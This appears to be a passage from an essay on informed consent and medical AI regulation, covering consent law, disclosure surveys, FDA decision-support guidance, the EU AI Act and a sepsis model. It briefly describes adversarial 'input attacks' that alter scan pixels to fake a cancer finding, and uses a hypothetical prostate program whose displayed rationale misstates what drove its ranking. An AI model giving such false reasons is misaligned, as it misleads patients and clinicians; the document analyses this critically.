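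Doctors must also mention reasonable alternatives. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died from fluid around his heart argued that his cardiologist should have offered him anti-inflammatory drugs. The court disagreed, holding that a doctor doesn't have to mention a treatment he or she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. If a disease has ten possible treatments and the doctor properly rules out six, the patient must hear about the other four. In the full judgment, the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), the court stresses that the doctor can't mention only the one he or she prefers. So a doctor whose software displays a single top-ranked treatment still has to work out which others are reasonable.

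All of these duties concern the treatment. A surgeon who explains its risks and alternatives has usually met these duties, whether the recommendation came from a textbook, a colleague or a computer. In one passage of the Montgomery judgment, the judges go a little further and say that a doctor should explain why she considers one option medically preferable. They meant the doctor's own reasons, and had no occasion to consider a doctor whose preference came from a program.

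### When the source of a recommendation matters

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery and carefully explains its risks, but doesn't tell him that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his record. Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, thinks an American court would probably find that she had obtained valid consent. On this view, an AI system is one more input to a doctor's judgment, like half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last thirty patients, and nobody expects doctors to list all of these.

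Cohen also considers situations in which a doctor might have to disclose AI use. Courts have found a breach of informed consent when a patient agreed to one surgeon and another operated. Similarly, if a doctor automatically adopts a program's advice, the program has arguably replaced the doctor as decision-maker. California's Supreme Court has also held that doctors must disclose financial or research interests that could affect their judgement. That would be relevant if a hospital bought a program to save money and it favoured cheaper treatments. The clearest case is a doctor who falsely denies relying on AI when a patient asks. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, gave a similar assessment five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She found little case law and, in most cases, no duty to disclose AI use.

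A patient with a good argument may still lose in an American court. Under the rule in Canterbury, the patient must show that an undisclosed risk actually caused harm and that a prudent person would probably have refused the treatment if told of it. Using a program to help choose an operation isn't itself an injury, so the patient would have to connect it with one.

Doctors may owe patients more information than a court would require. Knowing that a doctor used AI doesn't tell a patient how reliable it is, and neither fact explains why the AI recommended surgery.

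### Whether the doctor used AI

Many patients say they want to know when AI is used in their care. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025) reports recent US survey results collected by Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 people in December 2022, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI. In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 people, 63% chose "very true" for the statement that they would want notice of AI use in their care, and only a third were confident that health systems would use the technology responsibly.

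These results are a fair reason to tell patients, but they don't establish that AI use is material in the legal sense, because somebody can be uncomfortable with AI and still accept the same operation. Cohen suggests a more direct test, in which researchers describe a recommendation to two groups, mention AI to only one, and see whether fewer people in that group accept. He also cites a survey of more than 11,000 people in several countries about surgery by a robot that studies had shown to be better than a doctor. For major surgery, 69% of respondents in Nigeria were willing, compared with 27% in the UK. A robot that operates is very different from a program that advises, but the spread suggests that no single survey can show what "a reasonable patient" thinks. Attitudes have probably also changed since 2023, as more people have used AI.

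Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher who writes on medical AI, rejects a general duty to tell patients about AI use. He argues that the usual arguments for it, based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, all fail. He adds that such a duty could harm patients by giving hospitals and developers a way to avoid blame when they use a system badly. Mello and colleagues take a middle position. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that telling patients about every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. They would base the decision on how much physical harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. By that standard, a hospital needn't tell patients about the software that reads every ECG, but should probably mention a program that determines whether they have surgery.

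Some US states have passed disclosure laws without waiting for the courts. Since January 2025, California has required messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to include a notice saying so and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Texas has required clinicians since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and a broader Texas law covering AI in health care services and treatment took effect in January 2026. A Texas doctor can comply by saying that she used AI, without saying how often it is wrong or why it recommended what it did.

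### How reliable the system is

Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that AI brings its own risks, which doctors should sometimes disclose as they would other risks. In an "input attack", for example, an attacker changes a few pixels in a scan, too subtly for anyone to see, and can make a system classify harmless tissue as cancer with more than 99% confidence. The patient might then have unnecessary chemotherapy.

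American courts have often held that doctors need to disclose only risks inherent in a procedure, which would seem to exclude crimes by outsiders. Kiener replies that nobody has to break into the AI system to carry out an input attack. The system works as it should and still gives the wrong answer, so he argues that the weakness is inherent in the procedure. This answers the legal objection well, but his evidence that such attacks are likely is much weaker. Most of it concerns conventional attacks on hospital networks, which he himself distinguishes from input attacks. A reasonable patient would want to know about a real danger of this kind, but it's less clear that they would want to know about one demonstrated mainly in experiments.

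His argument about bias is more persuasive. He cites a finding that black women with breast cancer were less likely than white women to be tested for high-risk mutations, although both groups were similarly likely to carry them. A program that relies on those test results could misjudge black patients' risk. If a hospital knows that its program is less accurate for a group of patients, those patients have an obvious interest in knowing too.

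The doctor usually doesn't know about such a bias. Cohen doubts that an ordinary doctor, or even a hospital system, could detect it and explain it to a patient, and he thinks regulators are better placed to deal with it before the program reaches the clinic. Disclosing the bias also wouldn't correct it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, separate the duty to respect patients' choices from the duties to benefit them and treat them fairly, and a signed consent form can only help with respecting their choices.

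Cohen sensibly suggests that doctors might have to tell patients about their reliance on an AI system only if the system lacks good evidence of reliability. He too uses the example of aspirin. Patients don't need to hear that a doctor can't explain how a well-tested treatment works, but they would want to know if the doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball. But he also wonders why regulators shouldn't simply require the evidence.

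### A man with prostate cancer

Suppose Cohen's patient is 64 and has a slow-growing cancer. He can have his prostate removed or choose surveillance, which means regular blood tests, scans and biopsies, with treatment later if the cancer grows. Both are reasonable. In the British ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring, 2.2% of the surgery group and 3.1% of the monitoring group died of prostate cancer within about 15 years. The cancer spread in 4.7% of the surgery group and 9.4% of the monitoring group. But between seven and 12 years after joining, 18% to 24% of the surgery group wore pads for leaking urine, compared with 9% to 11% of the monitoring group.

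The man's doctor uses a program that estimates these risks for each patient and ranks the options. It ranks surgery first. He asks how likely he is to need pads, and she tells him that about 20 in 100 men like him do after surgery, compared with 8 in 100 under surveillance. If the program is calibrated for patients at this hospital, he can use those numbers to consider what the difference in risk would mean for his own life. He doesn't need to know whether the program based them on his age or his weight. The doctor should check that the estimate for surgery matches her own surgical team's results, because results vary between surgeons.

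Then he asks why the program ranks surgery first. The doctor reads out the rationale on her screen, that his tumour is close to the edge of the prostate and could spread beyond it. The scan confirms the position, and doctors do worry about tumours there. He agrees to surgery.

But the tumour's position hadn't affected the ranking. If an engineer changes the record to put the tumour in the middle of the prostate, the program still ranks surgery first, but if the engineer deletes three missed hospital appointments, it ranks surveillance first. The program had learned that men who miss appointments do worse under surveillance, presumably because nobody notices in time that their cancer has grown. It estimated the risk that his cancer would spread at 14% under surveillance and 5% after surgery. For similar men who keep their appointments, it estimates the risk under surveillance at 7%.

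He had missed those appointments while nursing his wife, who has since recovered. If the doctor had mentioned them, he could have told her that he would come to every scan. Surgery would then have lowered his risk of spread by about 2 percentage points instead of 9, while still raising his risk of needing pads by 12. He might well accept that added risk for a 9-point reduction but not for a 2-point one. The false reason also led him to ask the wrong questions. He could have paid for a second scan to check where the tumour was, even though the result couldn't have changed the ranking.

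The doctor probably hasn't broken the law, since she disclosed the risks and the alternative and believed the reason she gave. The best defence of leaving the program's reasoning out of the conversation is that doctor and patient don't need to know what the program used if they discuss everything relevant to each option. Here, a good doctor would have asked about the appointments anyway, because surveillance depends on them. The defence is weaker when the program has relied on something that doctors don't normally discuss.

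The Danish philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch think such cases put opaque AI in conflict with patient-centred medicine. They argue that as AI systems become more accurate, doctors will come under pressure to follow them, and will then be unable to tell patients how the advice takes account of their circumstances. The man understood his 20% risk of needing pads without any such account, but that figure did not answer his question about the ranking. Hildt notes that there is little empirical evidence on what explanations do for patients' autonomy, so both sides rely mostly on examples like this one.

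Kiener describes a related risk, that an AI system's implicit assumptions may not match a particular patient's situation. The assumption here was that a patient who had missed appointments would keep missing them. It could equally have been a value judgement, if the designers had set the program to rank by survival alone.

Once a patient knows of an assumption, he can do something about it. Cohen suggests that doctor and patient might change facts in the program and see how the recommendation changes. Doctors already use an online calculator that estimates a very premature baby's chance of survival from a few characteristics. With the prostate program, the doctor and patient could delete the missed appointments and see surveillance move into first place, but only if one of them thought to try it. Cohen worries that playing with a program might make people trust it more without answering their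 real concerns, and that few doctors have the time.

When the doctor doesn't know why the program ranked surgery first, she can say so: "The program puts surgery first. I can't tell you why, but I can tell you what I think." That tells the man less than the true reason would, but he can still doubt the ranking and ask for a second opinion. The sentence about the tumour's edge took away his reason to do either, and the experiment with skin photographs showed that fluent medical text easily sways lay people.

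### Do doctors know their own reasons?

This may seem to demand more of software than anyone demands of doctors. John Zerilli and colleagues argued more generally in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a classic experiment in 1977 in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices, and instead give whatever reason seems plausible.

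Doctors can also misreport the reasons for their decisions. In the 1990s Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked British general practitioners whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to a long series of imaginary patients. The researchers worked out statistically which facts predicted each doctor's decisions and compared them with the facts the doctor claimed to use. The two often differed, and doctors tended to claim that they used more facts than they did. Matton and colleagues later made much the same comparison with language models and also found mismatches.

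Psychologists have since disputed how far the stockings result goes. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before. A shopper who said the last pair seemed a bit better could then have been correctly reporting her reason, with position affecting the choice only through that impression. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are fairly accurate when they say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, and much less so when they explain themselves afterwards. A surgeon who talks through a scan as she reads it therefore gives a more reliable account than one who explains her decision a week later.

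Even if doctors are often wrong about their reasons, a doctor's stated reason constrains her advice. If she says she prefers surgery because the tumour is near the edge, and a new scan shows that it isn't, she has to change her advice or give the patient another justification, though people can be stubborn about this. By contrast, the prostate program's ranking stays the same wherever the tumour is. The contrast is weaker with a language model, which will often revise its advice when somebody corrects one of its reasons.

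Second opinions also work differently with AI systems. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can see another, who probably has somewhat different blind spots. But if both hospitals use the same program, the patient will get the same ranking for the same hidden reason, perhaps with a different explanation.

So the comparison with doctors does show that patients aren't entitled to a full account of what caused the advice they receive, because no doctor could provide one. But it doesn't justify the doctor in telling the man that the tumour's position explains the ranking when nobody at the hospital has evidence that it does.

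### A doctor with reasons of her own

Suppose instead that the doctor studies the scan and biopsy herself, decides that a tumour so close to the edge is better removed, and recommends surgery. She tells the man exactly what she told him before, but now she is giving her own reason, and she would reconsider if the scan turned out to be wrong. She has done what the judges in Montgomery asked. The program's reasons matter much less, because the man is relying on her judgement and can question it.

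That holds only if she would have recommended surgery anyway, which is hard for her to know. Suppose that, working alone, she would recommend surgery to 50 of 100 men for whom the choice is close, but with a program that ranks surgery first for all 100, she recommends it to 80. The ranking changed her advice for at least 30 of those 80 men, or about 38%. She'll have respectable clinical reasons to give all 80, and given Nisbett and Wilson's findings, we shouldn't expect her to be able to tell which men those were.

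The doctor could write down her own recommendation before she looks at the ranking. Then she would at least know when the program had changed her mind, and could tell the patient. But if the choice is that close, the patient's own preferences ought to decide it, and he gains little from a ranking. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, propose that the law move toward shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. A program suited to that would show the risks of each option without a ranking. The patient would see 14% and 5% side by side, but somebody would still need to tell him that the 14% assumes he'll miss his scans.

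## What medical device rules require

The doctor who told her patient that surgery ranked first because of his tumour's position was repeating a reason the software's developer had put on her screen. Medical device rules largely determine whether a developer must give a reason and whether anyone checks that it is true. In the United States, they also give developers a motive to provide reasons, because software that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice can avoid regulation as a device.

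### Decision support that isn't a device

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as ECG machines.
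2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

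The prostate program could probably qualify. It gives a doctor a ranked list of options, which the FDA accepts as a recommendation. If it takes the tumour's position from the radiologist's written report, it is using medical information. But if it measured the tumour on the scan itself, it would be analysing an image, and the FDA would treat it as a device no matter how well it explained its advice.

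The risk score for the woman with chest pain would be a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The agency regulates this software because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

A developer whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the software meets them. The exemption therefore relies on the clinician's review instead of the regulator's. But the law only requires that the developer intend to make that review possible, so the software stays exempt even if a doctor never opens the explanation.

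### What the clinician must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians several kinds of information about the basis for a recommendation:

- **Inputs:** what medical information the software uses, how to obtain it and why it is relevant.
- **Data:** which patients the developer learned from, so that clinicians can judge whether their own patients are similar.
- **Validation:** how the software performed in clinical studies, including any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely.
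- **The patient:** relevant facts about this person, including missing or unexpected values.
- **Logic:** the general method, in plain language, and how the software applied it to this patient.

The FDA expects this explanation no matter how complex the software is, even if it is proprietary. It also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

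In one of its examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines. The program qualifies if it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria and points out missing information. In another, a program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It doesn't qualify because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

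In both cases, a clinician can read the basis for the recommendation. If the kidney program applies a guideline's criteria and displays them, the clinician can check its rationale, and that rationale is the one the program actually used. A neural network trained on hospital records isn't based on such a document, so its developer could display a relevant guideline that played no part in the recommendation. The FDA includes AI in a list of methods that a developer might describe, but doesn't explain how a neural network could pass the test. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, slightly overstates this gap by describing the guidance as silent on AI.

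### Would the FDA catch a false reason?

The guidance comes closest to requiring a faithful rationale in Example 31, which describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The software uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still considers the software a device because the developer hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs, given enough detail about the training and validation data, or told clinicians the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

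Read literally, that wording excludes a list of variables that is only plausible. But the FDA doesn't ask developers to show that the variables they list actually affected the output.

Suppose the developer of the prostate program follows the guidance carefully. It discloses all 40 inputs, including the patient's appointment history, describes its data, and publishes good validation results. For this man, the program displays the tumour's position as the key variable. The validation results are accurate, but they cover the program's predictions, not its explanations. The FDA says some developers may also need usability testing. That would show whether doctors understand the display, but they could understand it even if the explanation were false.

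The guidance might indirectly exclude some strange reasons, because the FDA expects accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed research, to support the relevance of patient information. A developer would struggle to find such support for using the hour of a blood draw. Missed appointments are easier to defend, since they plausibly affect how safe surveillance is. If a language model reads a patient's whole record, the developer may be unable to list the inputs more specifically than "the record".

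A lawyer could also argue that a clinician who reads false variables isn't reviewing the basis for the recommendation. If so, the prostate program fails the fourth criterion and has always been an unauthorised device. The argument seems sound, but nobody can make it until someone discovers that the variables are false, and the FDA doesn't examine exempt software before it goes on sale.

An inspector who could run the program could look for false variables by changing the stated key variable for a sample of patients and checking whether the recommendation or the underlying risk estimates moved. If 5% of explanations named a variable with no influence, a random sample of 60 patients would include at least one such case with probability

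1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

Overlapping evidence would cause some false alarms, as it did with the five signs of meningitis, so the inspector would have to investigate each apparent failure. The guidance doesn't call for developers to do anything like this.

### Urgent decisions

Software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, since the FDA presumes that clinicians won't have time for the review. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it comes with an excellent explanation. This is sensible, because software should be tested beforehand if nobody can check its advice at the bedside.

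It is less clear which decisions count as urgent. The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar programs:

| Software the FDA doesn't intend to regulate | Similar software that it does |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
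| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, but doesn't say how far ahead the software predicts. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives a response within 24 hours as an example of what the FDA means by urgent. Covington points out that the agency never defines the term, and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many kinds of health care.

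Cooley also criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference to support its claim that urgency worsens automation bias. Newer experiments with doctors support the general concern about over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence about urgency because most didn't compare doctors who were short of time with doctors who weren't.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

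The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, but under the third criterion, on recommendations. Critics objected that the law's wording on recommendations doesn't mention urgency. On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved the rule to the fourth criterion, with much the same practical effect, and it removed some leftover wording in the version of 29 January.

The more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA expected a list of options, so a program that named one drug counted as a device. The agency still interprets the law that way, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

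Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. This matters because a doctor who sees only "stop apixaban" has to think of the case for continuing it in order to check the advice. But in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists shown five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those shown one.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. According to Cooley, the new guidance doesn't strictly prohibit them and includes several that the FDA doesn't intend to regulate. A risk score can therefore reach clinicians without the FDA checking its calibration.

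### What device review asks

If software is a device, the FDA usually has to clear or approve it before sale. Many developers get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA therefore doesn't always require a patient trial such as the Swedish breast screening trial.

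The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, recommends that developers describe their training and test data, show that the two are independent, and report results separately by sex, age, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment. It also recommends that labels state the device's known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease.

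This is mostly the evidence that reliabilists want, but the performance measures the FDA suggests for labels include sensitivity, specificity and AUC, and not calibration. A model can have an excellent AUC and still estimate every patient's risk at twice its true value.

In the draft, transparency means giving people information about a device's design and performance that they can understand and act on, not the model's actual reasons for each output. The FDA warns that explanation tools could "significantly mislead users" if developers don't design and validate them well. It recommends "appropriate testing" but doesn't specify in that passage what the tests should measure. A developer might show that doctors understand a heat map and find it useful without testing whether it reflects what the network used.

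The FDA also reports that suitable transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and that a model card (a short standard summary of a model) can increase trust. These effects are beneficial only if the device deserves that trust. Elsewhere in the draft, however, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

### Ranking software by risk

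The FDA's guidance refers developers to a framework that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in 2014. It covers software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that regulators treat as a device in its own right. The framework ranks it by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's information, with IV as the highest category:

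| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" management when it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" management when it supplies options or background information. The chest pain score concerns a critical condition and determines who has a second troponin test, so it would probably fall in category III. The prostate program might fall in category I if its developer presents it as background for a discussion.

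This framework helps regulators decide how much evidence to ask for. Unlike the American exemption, it doesn't lower a program's category because clinicians can review its reasons. But it depends on the developer's account of how clinicians will use the information, which can understate the program's influence. For example, if doctors nearly always follow the prostate program's ranking, the program does more than inform them.

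### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks the public about a similar grid for language models and other generative systems. One axis runs from giving information to acting alone, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make that advice less directive.

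The FDA's discussion paper proposes no rules and doesn't settle which generative AI products are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Formal policy could be months or years away, although the agency has made AI guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

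The FDA is considering an approach modelled on medical training. Developers would first put the finished product through standard tests, then confirm its performance in more realistic ones, ranging from a run on past patients' records to a prospective study. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers bring such products to market, lists ten areas for the standard tests. One is calibration, where false confidence counts as a safety failure. Another is whether answers stay consistent when evaluators repeat or reword a question.

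None of the ten assesses whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. The consistency tests could reveal reasons that change from run to run, but only if evaluators compare the reasons as well as the answers, and even then a model that gave the same false reason every time would pass.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring could reveal a loss of accuracy sooner than another study before launch would, but it is unlikely to reveal false reasons unless someone also tests the explanations.

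Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to give developers more of the responsibility, on the grounds that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. They probably are, but this is hard to reconcile with the exemption for decision support, which relies on clinicians to assess a developer's data and validation studies themselves.

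### The EU AI Act

In European law, by contrast, a good explanation doesn't exempt software from regulation. Under EU device rules, an independent body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, and two of its articles deal with how people use these devices.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

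Neither article clearly requires a system to give its actual reasons for each patient's result. A lawyer could argue that the doctor with the prostate program couldn't interpret its ranking correctly, because the program had given her a false reason for it. But a developer could reply that she knew what the ranking meant and how accurate it was. The articles' wording is general enough to allow both readings.

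Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In health care, these are mainly sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances, triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. A medical device is covered only if its use is on that list. The Danish software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest would probably qualify, but the prostate program wouldn't.

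Where the right applies, the organisation using the system must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". An emergency department might tell a patient that software suggested a low priority and that a nurse agreed because his pulse and breathing were normal. That could satisfy the article without explaining why the software made that suggestion.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's Parliament and Council agreed on new dates in May 2026. The requirements for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the delayed requirements, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so patients may not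 be able to use it before December 2027.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where those articles wouldn't apply automatically, leaving AI to future rules under device law.

### The procedure "actually applied"

EU data protection law comes closer to requiring the real reasons. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have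 changed the result. If the company that produced the score claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

An explanation of that kind would have helped the man with prostate cancer by showing him that surveillance would have ranked first if he had kept his appointments. The false reason about the tumour's position would have failed the same test.

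However, the right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the court extended this to scores on which somebody else "draws strongly" when making the decision. The rule doesn't apply if a doctor weighs the ranking against her own assessment, but it might if she follows the ranking almost every time, though the court hasn't ruled on a medical case. So a patient has the strongest claim to the program's actual reasons when the doctor has contributed least to the decision.

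### Information in American health records

Separate federal rules cover AI predictions inside electronic health records, which is where American clinicians mostly see them. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for their record systems have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The January 2024 rule that requires this lists 31 items, including a tool's purpose, its inputs, how well it performed in tests, and how the developer checked it for unfairness and how often they update it. The rule applies whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device, so it can cover software that no regulator has reviewed.

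Companies have to supply these details only for tools they provide as part of their own record systems. If a hospital adds another developer's model, the record system must have somewhere to store the same information, but the company that makes the system doesn't have to obtain it. The details also describe the tool in general, so a doctor could learn from them that the prostate program uses appointment history, but not that appointment history had determined this man's ranking.

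In December 2025, the health department office that wrote the rule proposed removing the list as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

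## Sorting clinical decisions by what they need from the model

Device rules sort software by its intended use and the seriousness of the patient's condition. A hospital needs finer categories, because the same program can be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. A senior intensive care doctor told Rahman and colleagues in an interview that they would trust their alert software to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

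### Five questions

1. Has anyone validated the output for patients like this one, and for this use? If so, and none of the other questions raises a problem, a calibrated output is enough, as it nearly is for breast and eye screening.
2. Can the clinician check the advice before acting on it? If so, the system should supply checkable evidence, including evidence against its own advice. If not, as in the urgent decisions that the FDA singles out, safety depends on earlier testing.
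3. Does the clinician know something the model may not? The clinician then needs a true list of the inputs, preferably with their weights, to avoid counting a finding twice.
4. Does the choice turn on the patient's values? The developer then has to state what the system tries to maximise and what it assumes about the patient.
5. Is someone owed grounds they can contest? People whom a hospital refuses a liver, or an insurer refuses a nursing home place, need the grounds that actually decided the matter. That calls for a faithful rationale, or at least a faithful statement of the rule.

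Many decisions need more than one of these things. A doctor choosing an insulin dose can check the advice against recent glucose readings, but if the doctor knows that the patient has just refused lunch, they also need the list of inputs to see whether it includes that fact.

A faithful rationale is the hardest of these to get, so it makes sense to require one only where nothing easier will do. That is the case, for example, when somebody has a right to contest the decision, or when the decision's results can't reveal a mistake, since the model's reasons may then be the only sign that something is wrong.

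### When nobody can supply a faithful rationale

A hospital can use a readable model instead, though it may be less accurate. For example, doctors considering whether to attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart stops can use conventional scores. *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores* tested two of them on 501 cardiac arrests in Swedish hospitals and found AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.70.

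Clinicians can also decide without the AI. This does little harm when a guideline covers the case well, but a lot of harm when the system is much more accurate than they are.

The remaining option is an independent second judgment. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of cases and a doctor does in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2% of cases. They will disagree in 26%, so the hospital needs a way to settle disagreements. But if the doctor reads the system's persuasive rationale first, the doctor will tend to repeat its errors, and both could be wrong in as many as 10% of cases. A second AI system trained on the same records will also tend to make the same errors as the first.

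### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each adult patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In outside tests, the AUC of its first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using a second version, which Epic designed so that each health system could retrain it on its own records.

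Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four, but its performance still varied widely:

| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
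|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even a good local threshold can't help when the model lacks data. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's cases began before a usable score existed.

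In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn that the model's scores aren't probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. They ran the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the results. Its accuracy varied across three widely used definitions of sepsis, with an AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, and the share of visits that involved sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

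A sepsis alarm needs local validation and should come with a figure staff can use, such as "about one in five patients with this alarm develops sepsis". It doesn't need a faithful rationale, because a nurse will examine the patient anyway.

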